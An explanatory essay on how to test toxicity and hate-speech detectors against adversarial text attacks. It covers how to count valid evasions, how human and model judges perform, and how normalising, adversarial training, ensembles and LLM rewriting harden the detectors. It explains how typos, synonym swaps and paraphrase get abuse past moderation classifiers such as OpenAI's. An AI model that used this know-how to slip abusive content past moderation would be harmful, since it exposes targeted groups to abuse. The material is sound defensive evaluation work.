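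This problem gets worse as detectors improve. A perfect detector would flag every toxic text and nothing else, so the only way past it would be to remove the toxicity. An attack with loose constraints could still have an ASR of 100% against it, but none of the successes would be valid.

Becker and colleagues suspect something like this happened with omni-moderation. TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against it than against the older text-moderation, but changed more words to do so. They think omni-moderation may have been right not to flag some of the altered texts, because the attack had replaced the words that named the target group. When TextFooler had to leave those words alone, its ASR was 13 points lower against omni-moderation than against text-moderation.

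Readers should judge the toxicity of the altered text directly, because checking that its meaning is the same isn't enough. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that an edit can preserve the meaning and still change the correct label. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the answer. Toxicity similarly depends on tone. "You are not very bright" means much the same as "You are stupid", but a moderator might remove only the second. Changing "idiot" to "coward" changes the meaning, but the comment is still an insult.

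### What human readers found

For HateBench, Shen and colleagues picked 30 texts at random and collected the altered versions that each of five attacks produced against each of three detectors, 450 in all. Three of the researchers judged whether each altered version was still hateful and still targeted the same identity group. Their agreement was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.788 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

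Each cell in the table gives the share of outputs that were still equally hateful, then the valid success rate calculated from that share. Outputs from the restricted version of TextFooler were annotated separately in the same way.

| Attack | Perspective | text-moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 76.0%, 59% | 87.5%, 64% | 81.0%, 61% |
| TextBugger | 84.6%, 72% | 88.5%, 74% | 100.0%, 78% |
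| PWWS | 71.4%, 67% | 83.3%, 75% | 76.9%, 68% |
| TextFooler | 73.3%, 71% | 92.6%, 90% | 85.7%, 84% |
| TextFooler, restricted | 95.4%, 81% | 96.2%, 92% | 100.0%, 95% |
| Paraphrase | 34.8%, 29% | 44.4%, 42% | 39.1%, 33% |

Paraphrase had an ASR of 82% to 94%, which made it look about as strong as the other attacks, but well under half of its outputs were still as hateful as the original text. On Perspective, TextFooler's lead of 12 percentage points over TextBugger disappears when only outputs that are still as hateful are counted.

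These calculations assume that the annotators' percentages cover only successful attacks. Shen and colleagues don't say so, but DeepWordBug's 76.0% on Perspective is 19 out of 25, and no whole number out of 30 gives that percentage. They probably left out about five texts on which the attack had failed.

Zhu and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 texts from a much larger collection, the 936,742 raw outputs of the 25 attacks used for TaeBench. Three annotators judged whether each text was toxic, and three judged whether it was natural, meaning that a person could plausibly have written it. A fourth person settled disagreements. They estimate that 88.5% of the raw outputs were toxic and 79.6% were natural. The margin of error for the first figure is about four percentage points.

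The 88.5% isn't directly comparable with the HateBench figures. TaeBench's annotators applied a general definition of toxicity, so a text could pass even if the insult was milder than the original or aimed at someone else. HateBench's annotators would have rejected a text that attacked a different group.

### When the attack with the lower success rate is stronger

Most of the invalid successes in HateBench came from replacing the words that named the target group. The restricted version of TextFooler prevents this. It has a lower ASR on Perspective but more valid successes:

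unrestricted: 0.966 × 0.733 = 0.71

restricted: 0.852 × 0.954 = 0.81

Out of 119 seed texts, the unrestricted attack has about 84 valid successes and the restricted attack about 97. A tester who chose the attack with the highest ASR would therefore have chosen the one with fewer valid successes. The restricted attack also does better on the other two detectors, though by only two points on text-moderation.

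The samples are too small to be sure of the difference on Perspective. The 73.3% probably represents 22 texts out of 30, which gives a 95% interval of 56% to 86%. The 95.4% is closest to 21 out of 22, which gives an interval of 78% to 99%. Even if both ASRs were exact, the valid success rate could be from 54% to 83% for the unrestricted attack and from 67% to 85% for the restricted one.

Becker and colleagues repeated the restricted attack on the same three sets of texts as their other tests. The table gives its ASR.

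| Detector | Same texts | New sample | Regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 85.7% | 76.7% | 80.8% |
| omni-moderation | 82.5% | 83.3% | 87.6% |
| TweetHate | 91.7% | 92.8% | 93.3% |

Becker and colleagues also read ten outputs of each attack on the original texts:

| Detector | Unrestricted: still equally hateful | Valid success rate | Restricted: still equally hateful | Valid success rate |
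|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 8 of 10 | 77% | 10 of 10 | 86% |
| omni-moderation | 7 of 10 | 69% | 10 of 10 | 83% |
| TweetHate | 9 of 10 | 88% | 9 of 10 | 83% |

The restricted attack has a higher share of texts that are still toxic on two detectors and a lower share on the third. With ten texts, a single judgement changes the share by ten points, so this is only weak support for the original result. The check also casts some doubt on the low figures for Paraphrase. On TweetHate, eight of its ten rewrites were still equally hateful, compared with 39% in the original study.

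All these valid success rates may also underestimate what an attacker could do, because the search stops at the first text that the detector doesn't flag. On the invented detector, a search that reaches "You are a silly fool" stops there. If a reader rejects that version as too mild, the tester records no valid success for the seed text. But misspelling both insults would also have got past the detector, and people would still have recognised them. An attacker could reject the mild version and keep searching.

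Protecting a list of words works for hate speech because the names of identity groups are easy to list. It doesn't help with "incompetent idiots", where the attack removed the insult and left the target unchanged. For ordinary insults, a tester could list acceptable substitutes for each common one and let the attack use only those.

### How strict the constraints should be

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would give. Later researchers disputed this, mostly with evidence from news stories and reviews.

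Morris and colleagues objected to earlier studies asking readers whether two texts were "similar", since readers might agree simply because few words differed. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's outputs averaged 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. A grammar checker found more errors in half of TextFooler's outputs than in the corresponding originals.

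They then tightened TextFooler's limits until readers agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. The new version required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the sentence encodings, and it rejected any edit that added a grammatical error. The table shows the results against BERT classifiers.

| Texts | Meaning preserved, out of 5 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
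| Full film reviews | 3.41 to 4.06 | 85.0% to 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 to 3.94 | 93.2% to 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 to 4.18 | 86.6% to 10.6% |

Most of the fall came from the stricter limit on word similarity. Removing only that limit brought the ASR on these texts back up to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the grammar check raised it by at most about one percentage point.

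Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) took the criticism further in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They collected 100 substitutions from each of four attacks and showed each one to five crowd workers, with some of the surrounding text. The workers rated on a seven-point scale whether the meaning was the same. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 13% of PWWS's averaged above 5, the score for "somewhat agree".

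An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all of them would be acceptable. If each substitution has a probability p of being acceptable and the attack makes i of them, the estimate is:

probability that all are acceptable = p^i

If each substitution independently has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning, the chance that the whole text keeps its meaning is 24% after one substitution, 6% after two and 0.3% after four. They averaged over the number of words that each attack changed and concluded that 96% to 99% of the successes did not preserve the meaning.

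That conclusion doesn't carry over to toxicity. TextFooler changed about eight words in a typical HateBench text, and 0.24^8 is about 1 in 90,000, yet annotators found that 73% to 93% of its outputs were still equally hateful. A comment can survive several poor substitutions as long as the words that make it toxic still do so. The formula also treats the substitutions as independent. If good ones tend to occur together in the same text, more texts will have only good substitutions than the formula predicts. (Hauser and colleagues argue that the estimate is more likely to be too generous, partly because readers become less tolerant as the number of changes grows.)

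Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news stories. About 20% were synonyms for the word's meaning in the story, and 75% were synonyms for a different meaning. TextFooler's embedding was even less reliable, with an average of only 1.2 synonyms for any meaning of a word among its 30 nearest neighbours.

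The 20% figure is also too strict as a test for toxicity, because a replacement can work as an insult without being a dictionary synonym. But it shows that the attack's name and word source are poor guides to whether its outputs are valid.

Researchers also disagree about whether readers should be unable to notice the edits. In a test by Morris and colleagues, people could tell TextFooler's altered sentences from real ones 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the stricter limits, this fell to 59%. Such a test makes sense for a student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker, because the teacher will also read the essay. Morris and colleagues accept that it doesn't always apply, for example to a pirated PDF whose readers know that someone has altered the file and don't mind.

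Readable abuse usually works even if the edits are noticeable, since a person can see that a word is misspelled and still be insulted. A toxicity test that demands perfect grammar or unnoticeable changes will therefore miss attacks that work. The strict version of TextFooler is useful for finding out whether a classifier copes with careful rewording, but its low success rates shouldn't reassure a moderator. If a test has no constraints, some altered texts may no longer be toxic, and the classifier's correct decisions on them would count as successful attacks. It is best to require that the text is still readable and toxic in the same way, and to report grammar and naturalness separately.

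### Sentence-similarity scores

The similarity between two sentence encodings takes little enough compute to calculate for every candidate, but it often doesn't separate good substitutions from bad ones.

Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news stories with different kinds of substitute and measured similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with true synonyms. Even with random common words, the similarity mostly stayed above about 0.80, while attacks often set their minimum around 0.85 or lower. The encoder gives high scores to any two sentences that share most of their words.

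In the HateBench reproduction, a tester relying on the similarity score would have chosen the wrong version of TextFooler. On Perspective, the unrestricted version's outputs had an average similarity of 0.871 and the restricted version's 0.844. But when ten outputs from each were checked by hand, eight of the unrestricted version's were still equally hateful, compared with all ten of the restricted version's. DeepWordBug's misspellings scored lowest, at 0.776, but nine of its ten outputs were still equally hateful. People can often read a misspelled word that the encoder doesn't recognise.

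The similarity scores do have some use. Hauser and colleagues found that people were much more likely to accept a substitution when the word and sentence similarities were high. In HateBench, Paraphrase had by far the lowest similarity on every detector and the lowest share of equally hateful outputs. A low score can therefore be a good reason to check a text, but a high score doesn't show that the text is still toxic.

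The way an attack applies the similarity limit also affects its success rate. Hauser and colleagues kept TextFooler's limits but compared each version with the original text instead of the previous one, which stopped the text from gradually drifting. TextFooler's ASR fell from 85.0% to 24.9% on news stories and from 90.5% to 49.2% on business reviews. Removing the similarity limit from the original attack had raised ASR by less than four points, so the original check had little effect.

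### Models as judges

A language model can assess a text's meaning and tone, so it may be a better substitute for human readers than a similarity score. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label the hate speech they had generated. Its labels matched the human ones for 86.4% of 7,838 texts from the original HateBench dataset, and for 87.6% of 900 newly generated texts that the team labelled by hand.

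None of these texts had been attacked. The model disagreed with people most often, 29% of the time, on texts written by OPT, an older model whose output can be incoherent. Attacked texts are often clumsy too, so the model could agree with people less often on those.

The model also made more errors in one direction. It labelled 17.8% of the non-hateful texts as hateful but missed only 8.2% of the hateful ones. If it made errors at the same rates on attacked texts, and only 35 out of 100 successes were still hateful, it would report:

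35 × 0.918 + 65 × 0.178 ≈ 44

If 95 were still hateful, it would report about 88. The judge would therefore make a bad attack look better and a good one look worse. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share the judge calls hateful − 0.178) / (0.918 − 0.178)

The error rates need to come from a human-labelled sample of attacked texts, since they may differ from the rates on ordinary text.

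Becker and colleagues' prompt tests only whether a text is hateful. When they checked attacked texts by hand, the texts usually stayed hateful, but they stopped targeting the original group more often than they stopped being hateful. A judge with that prompt would miss this most common failure, so a tester should also show it the seed text and ask whether both texts target the same group.

A judge that is itself a toxicity classifier creates another problem, because the attack may fool the judge as well as the detector. This can happen in TaeBench's filtering. Zhu and colleagues removed duplicates, then texts with grammatical errors, then unnatural texts, and finally kept only texts that two models both classified as toxic. One was a small Mistral language model that was 76% accurate in their tests, and the other was a RoBERTa classifier they trained on 3,200 human-labelled examples. The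 human estimates come from samples of 200 texts at each stage.

| Stage | Texts left | Toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness filter | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity filter | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Only 28% of the raw outputs survived, but more than two thirds of the texts removed were duplicates, so the other 72% were not necessarily invalid. The grammar check, which used LanguageTool as Morris and colleagues did, removed about 50,000 texts without improving either human rating. Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool misses many errors in verb forms. When they put an average of 4.4 wrong verbs into each of 1,039 news texts, it reported about one error per text.

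The toxicity filter raised the toxic share from 88.0% to 94.2%, but it also cut the estimated number of toxic texts from about 353,000 to 249,000. It therefore discarded about 104,000 toxic texts to remove 33,000 harmless ones. Sampling error makes these numbers rough, but most of the discarded texts were probably toxic.

Those were texts that people would call toxic and at least one of the two models would not. They may include some of the most effective adversarial examples, since an edit that fools one classifier often fools another. A detector tested only on the filtered set could therefore miss fewer texts than it would if tested on all the valid examples. It would be safer to use a model to sort the texts and have people read a sample of both those it rejects and those it accepts.

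### Planning a human check

Human ratings also depend on how the tester runs the check. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many crowd workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, presumably because both words fit the sentence. The researchers added an explanation to the instructions and included test pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", to reject careless workers.

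For a toxicity test, readers should see the seed text and the altered text together, with the changes highlighted. They should answer separate questions about whether the altered text is still toxic, has the same target, and is about as severe. HateBench asked the first two. Without the third, "silly fool" might count as a valid replacement for "stupid idiot".

Readers who know that every text started out as abuse may also see abuse that other readers would miss. A second group can judge the altered texts without the originals beside them, mixed with unedited toxic and harmless texts. Readers don't call all the unedited toxic texts toxic either, so the share they do call toxic provides a baseline, as it did in the DistFlip study.

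The sample needs to be larger than in most of these studies. If about three quarters of the successes are valid, estimating that share to within ten percentage points takes about 72 texts, and estimating it to within five points takes about 290. The tester should draw the texts at random from the successes of each attack on each detector, because pooling the attacks would have hidden the difference between TextFooler and Paraphrase.

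When readers reject a text, the tester can also rerun the search on the seed with the rejected substitution blocked. This better estimates what a patient attacker could achieve, but the extra queries count towards the query budget. Using a model instead of readers to reject texts could save time. The search would then select for texts that pass the model's check as well as the detector's, so people would still have to read a sample of the final results.

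## Testing a detector that has been hardened

Operators can harden a detector by cleaning up text before scoring it, training the detector on adversarial examples, or combining several models. A tester then has to attack the hardened detector from scratch, because a detector can learn to catch every adversarial example from the last test and still be just as easy to evade with new ones.

### Cleaning the text first

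A normaliser converts unusual characters to ordinary ones, and a spelling corrector replaces unknown words with the words the writer probably meant. On the invented detector, correcting "idoit" to "idiot" restores the full weight of 2.0. Neither tool changes "silly fool", because both words are spelled correctly.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that used look-alike letters and invisible characters to cut a hate speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. A normaliser can undo such edits only if its table of look-alikes is complete. For example, Unicode's standard compatibility conversion turns a monospace "t" into an ordinary one but leaves a Cyrillic letter that looks like "a" unchanged.

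A spelling corrector can also produce the wrong word. "Idot" is one edit away from both "idiot" and "dot", and correcting it to "dot" removes the insult. The surrounding words usually make clear which word was meant. In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, the 2019 paper with the word-list attack, Kurita and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder to recover a disguised word from its letters and its context. Combined with training on artificially misspelled text, the autoencoder restored much of the accuracy lost to the attack.

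A denoiser has nothing to repair when an attacker replaces an insult with a real word that fits the sentence. Similarly, Chai and colleagues say that spelling correction and filters for unusual words work well on typos and rare synonyms but less well on common synonyms and rewritten sentences.

Testers should run the search against the whole system, including the spelling corrector. If they attack the detector alone and then pass the results through the corrector, the corrector will repair many of the misspellings and the system will look safer than it is. A search against the whole system can find misspellings like "idot" that the corrector gets wrong.

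### Old adversarial examples and new searches

In adversarial training, developers attack their own detector, label the altered texts as toxic, and add them to the training data. Zhu and colleagues added about 198,000 TaeBench examples to 1.48 million Jigsaw comments. The resulting detector, based on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), missed 14.6% of the adversarial examples in TaeBench's test set, compared with 75.0% for a detector trained on the Jigsaw comments alone.

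Zhu and colleagues tested the hardened detector on examples they had made by attacking earlier detectors, and did not run a new search against the hardened one. The training and test examples also seem to come from the same 25 attacks. The result mainly shows that the detector learned to recognise the kinds of edit those attacks make, although the paper describes it as more robust "even against unseen attacks".

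Such a test can be misleading, as the invented detector shows. Suppose its operator sees "You are a silly fool" get through and raises the weight of "fool" to 1.5 and of "silly" to 1.0. The old example now scores 0.75, so the miss rate on old examples falls from 100% to zero. But a new search with the same small thesaurus finds "You are a silly dunce", which scores 0.40, so the ASR on this seed text is still 100%.

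Bespalov and colleagues hardened each detector with examples from one ToxicTrap attack, then ran the ToxicTrap search again on the hardened detector. They also hardened the tweet detector with examples from five other attacks: DeepWordBug, TextBugger, A2T, PWWS and TextFooler.

| Detector | Training | ASR | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, two labels | ordinary | 99.3% | 48 | 6.8% |
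| | one attack | 60.3% | 104 | 13.0% |
| Jigsaw, six labels | ordinary | 98.8% | 49 | 7.0% |
| | one attack | 71.7% | 91 | 11.8% |
| Tweets, three classes | ordinary | 72.2% | 48 | 19.4% |
| | one attack | 11.2% | 75 | 33.1% |
| | five attacks | 6.1% | 78 | 33.2% |

None of the studies discussed here tests the same hardened toxicity detector against both old examples and a new search. The closest comparison is between two DistilBERT detectors trained on Jigsaw comments. Hardening one cut its miss rate on old examples by about four fifths, from 75.0% to 14.6%. Hardening the other cut the success rate of a new search by only about two fifths, from 99.3% to 60.3%.

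The kind of test may not explain the whole gap, because the detectors were also trained differently. TaeBench's examples came from 25 attacks, while the detector tested with a new search was trained on examples from one. More varied training might have helped that detector, as it seems to have helped on tweets.

On the Jigsaw detectors, hardening also roughly doubled both the number of queries the attack used and the share of words it changed. Texts with more changed words are less likely to keep the original insult, so the valid success rate may have fallen further than the ASR. Bespalov and colleagues did not have people check the altered texts.

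The 6.1% result on tweets needs a stronger test before anyone relies on it. The new attacks all used greedy search, although beam search had done much better against the ordinary tweet detector. ToxicTrap was also not a very new test for the detector hardened with five attacks, because those attacks use many of the same synonyms and typos. A tester should include an attack that works differently, such as one that paraphrases whole sentences.

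The detector hardened with five attacks also did worse on unedited tweets. Its F1 score, averaged over the three classes, fell from 0.730 to 0.685. The average doesn't show whether it missed more abuse, flagged more harmless tweets or confused hateful tweets with offensive ones. The ASR would not show an increase in missed abuse either.

Old examples are still useful as a first check because scoring a stored set takes only one query per text, whereas running 20 versions of ToxicTrap against one two-label detector took Zhu and colleagues about 30 hours. If the hardened detector misses most of the old examples, the tester already knows that the defence has failed. If it catches them, the tester still needs to run a new search.

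### Ensembles and language-model rewriting

An ensemble combines the scores of several detectors, so an attacker has to find edits that lower the combined score. That is harder than fooling one detector, but a search can use the combined score to choose edits. Edits that fool one detector also often fool others.

Chai and colleagues add a language model to the ensemble. Their framework, LLM-SGA, has three steps:

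1. Ask a Llama model to rewrite the incoming text N times without changing its meaning.
2. Score the original and every rewrite with the detector.
3. Average the scores and compare the result with the threshold.

Suppose someone misspells both insults in "You are a stupid idiot", which lowers the invented detector's score to 0.20. If two rewrites restore the correct spelling, each scores 0.89. The average of all three scores is 0.66, so the detector flags the text.

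The rewrites can also make the detector worse. If the language model turns the unaltered insult into "You are a silly fool" and "You are not very clever", the insult scores 0.89 and the rewrites score 0.33 and 0.20. The average is 0.47, so the system passes a text that the detector alone would have flagged.

There is some reason to worry about this. HateBench's Paraphrase attack got most hateful texts past the detectors with the same kind of rewriting. The comparison is only a warning, because Paraphrase could try several rewrites and needed just one to pass, while LLM-SGA averages them. Becker and colleagues suspect that safety training in the rewriting model, BLOOMZ-3B, made some rewrites less hateful. Chai and colleagues chose an open Llama model because many advanced models refuse to work with harmful text.

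They also give a lower limit on the probability of a correct verdict:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1) × δ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the scores, and δ is the distance between the expected score and the threshold. With σ = 0.3, δ = 0.2 and ten rewrites, the limit is 80%. It applies only if the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold and the scores vary independently. One language model produces all the rewrites from the same text, so their scores may well be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit in this example falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

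The full system, ARHOCD, scores every version of the text with five detectors: BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT. It first gives less weight to versions on which the detectors disagree and to detectors whose scores vary widely between versions. A small neural network then adjusts these weights. Adversarial training alternates between the detectors and this network, using separate data for each.

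Chai and colleagues tested the approach on hate speech, extremist posts and rumours. Their main results are for PHEME, a set of 6,425 news-related tweets labelled as rumour or non-rumour, so the figures below don't measure toxicity detection. Each cell gives the ASR. TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler, TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase parts of a text, and ExplainDrive mixes typos with other edits.

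| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT, adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| BERT, text cleaned by a language model | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| BERT, LLM-SGA | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Five detectors, LLM-SGA | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Adversarial training alone helped much less than rewriting did. LLM-SGA did only slightly better than asking a language model to clean the text, and it did worse against TREPAT. Adding four more detectors helped most clearly against ExplainDrive.

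Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know how the detector works, but they do not make clear whether the attacks queried the complete system, including its rewrites. If the attacks queried only BERT, the low rates would show only that the resulting texts transferred poorly to the complete system. Searching against the complete system would be slow because, with ten rewrites and five detectors, each query takes 55 detector scores. A 300-query search would take 16,500 scores and 3,000 rewrites.

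In a second experiment, they scored ARHOCD on adversarial texts prepared in advance, which is closer to a test on old examples. The ASR was 10.6% for kinds of attack that ARHOCD had trained on and 13.2% for ExplainDrive, which it hadn't. Using BERT alone raised the ExplainDrive figure to 30.7%, while using fixed weights raised it only to 14.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having several detectors, and an operator could get much of it without the elaborate weighting.

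The hate speech test set is too small to measure success rates precisely. Chai and colleagues used ETHOS, which has 998 comments, and kept 100 for testing. About 44 of those would be hateful. With that many seed texts, an ASR of 20% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

### OpenAI's change of moderation model

OpenAI replaced text-moderation with omni-moderation, which allows a test on a live service. Becker and colleagues ran new searches against omni-moderation, starting from the seed texts that Shen and colleagues had used against the older model. The query column gives the average number of queries for the old model, then for the new one.

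| Attack | text-moderation | omni-moderation | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 72.8% | 71.1% | 100, 106 |
| TextBugger | 83.3% | 77.2% | 137, 185 |
| PWWS | 90.3% | 86.0% | 456, 502 |
| TextFooler | 97.4% | 99.1% | 222, 310 |
| TextFooler, restricted | 95.5% | 82.5% | not reported, 435 |
| Paraphrase | 93.9% | 92.0% | 11, 13 |

The attack success rate fell for five of the six attacks, but several changes are tiny. For example, the two DeepWordBug rates are consistent with 83 and 81 successes out of 114 texts. Only the 13-point fall for restricted TextFooler, which can't change the names of identity groups, is clearly larger than sampling error would explain.

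Unrestricted TextFooler's rise also amounts to about two texts, from 111 successes to 113, and the attack needed 40% more queries against omni-moderation. The rise may not show a weakness at all if many of the successes came from removing the target group from the text, as Becker and colleagues suspect.

Their reading of ten altered texts only partly supports that explanation. The readers judged all ten still hateful, though three no longer targeted the original group. Those three don't count as valid successes, but a detector that passed them may still have made a mistake. The rise is therefore weak evidence of a new vulnerability, but it doesn't show that omni-moderation was right.

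Omni-moderation remains easy to evade. DeepWordBug got 71.1% of the texts through with simple typos, and eight of the ten results that Becker and colleagues read were as hateful as the originals. If that share holds for the rest, the valid success rate is about 57%.

The comparison also doesn't show why the results changed. The shared threshold may have been stricter for omni-moderation. When Becker and colleagues chose the best threshold for each model on the HateBench texts, both models had an F1 score of 0.838, so the new model was no better overall at separating hateful from harmless text. Attacks prepared on a RoBERTa surrogate transferred less often to omni-moderation than to the older model on the original seed texts, but more often on newly generated hate speech. Becker and colleagues suggest that the update may have improved robustness mainly on texts like those in HateBench.

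### False flags after hardening

Adversarial training can make a detector treat edited text as toxic. In the invented detector, the higher weights for "silly" and "fool" also raise the score of "I was a silly fool to trust the weather forecast" from 0.33 to 0.75, so the detector now flags a harmless joke.

Zhu and colleagues measured this effect with harmless Jigsaw comments that they had edited until an earlier detector flagged them. They added about 1,500 of these comments, labelled as harmless, to the training data and called the larger dataset TaeBench+. The toxic examples still outnumbered them by about 130 to one, so a "balanced" version repeated the harmless ones more often.

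| Detector | Added training data | Adversarial examples missed | Edited harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | none | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| | TaeBench | 14.6% | 75.1% |
| | TaeBench+ | 12.7% | 65.5% |
| | balanced TaeBench+ | 16.3% | 53.0% |
| Detoxify | none | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| | TaeBench | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| | TaeBench+ | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| | balanced TaeBench+ | 22.9% | 4.0% |

(Zhu and colleagues trained this Detoxify model themselves, so its rates differ from those of the ready-made version in their transfer tests.)

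Training on TaeBench alone increased the false-flag rate on these texts by about 19 points for DistilBERT and 21 for Detoxify. Training on the balanced version reversed nearly all of that increase and kept most of the improvement in catching adversarial examples. But DistilBERT still flagged more than half of the edited harmless texts. These are old examples too, so the results don't show how easily a new search could make the hardened detectors flag harmless text.

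Training on TaeBench lowered each detector's F1 score on the ordinary Jigsaw test set by only about one point, so that test barely showed the problem with false flags. The edited harmless comments were chosen to cause false flags, so the false-flag rates on them are much higher than a site would see on normal traffic. An operator also needs to know how often the hardened detector flags harmless comments with accidental typos or unusual spellings.

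Dialect and reclaimed words (former slurs that a group now uses for itself) should be tested separately. Neither TaeBench nor ToxicTrap reports how often detectors wrongly flag them. A hardened detector may treat normal dialect spellings as disguised words, and a spelling corrector may turn an unfamiliar word into an insult.

Adversarial training can also spread mistakes in the original labels. One seed text labeled toxic in the ToxicTrap study begins "My neighbors hate me cuz i smoke weed", which insults nobody. Another is a tweet asking for "more queer lady Templars", and one version of the attack changed "queer" to "cheerful". If developers added the altered tweet to the training data, still labeled toxic, they would train the detector to flag harmless text.

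Lowering the threshold can cause similar errors without any retraining. Becker and colleagues found that most of their detectors wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including one from a writer who was glad to be gay. The original study's results didn't show this problem, and Becker and colleagues attribute it to their own choice of thresholds.

An overall false-flag rate can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of a site's harmless comments are in a particular dialect, and hardening raises the false-flag rate for those comments from 4% to 10%. That would raise the site's overall rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Testers should therefore measure the false-flag rate before and after hardening on separate sets of harmless comments, including one for each relevant dialect and one for comments with reclaimed words. If false flags rise, the operator can add similar harmless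 comments to the training data, but not the test comments themselves.
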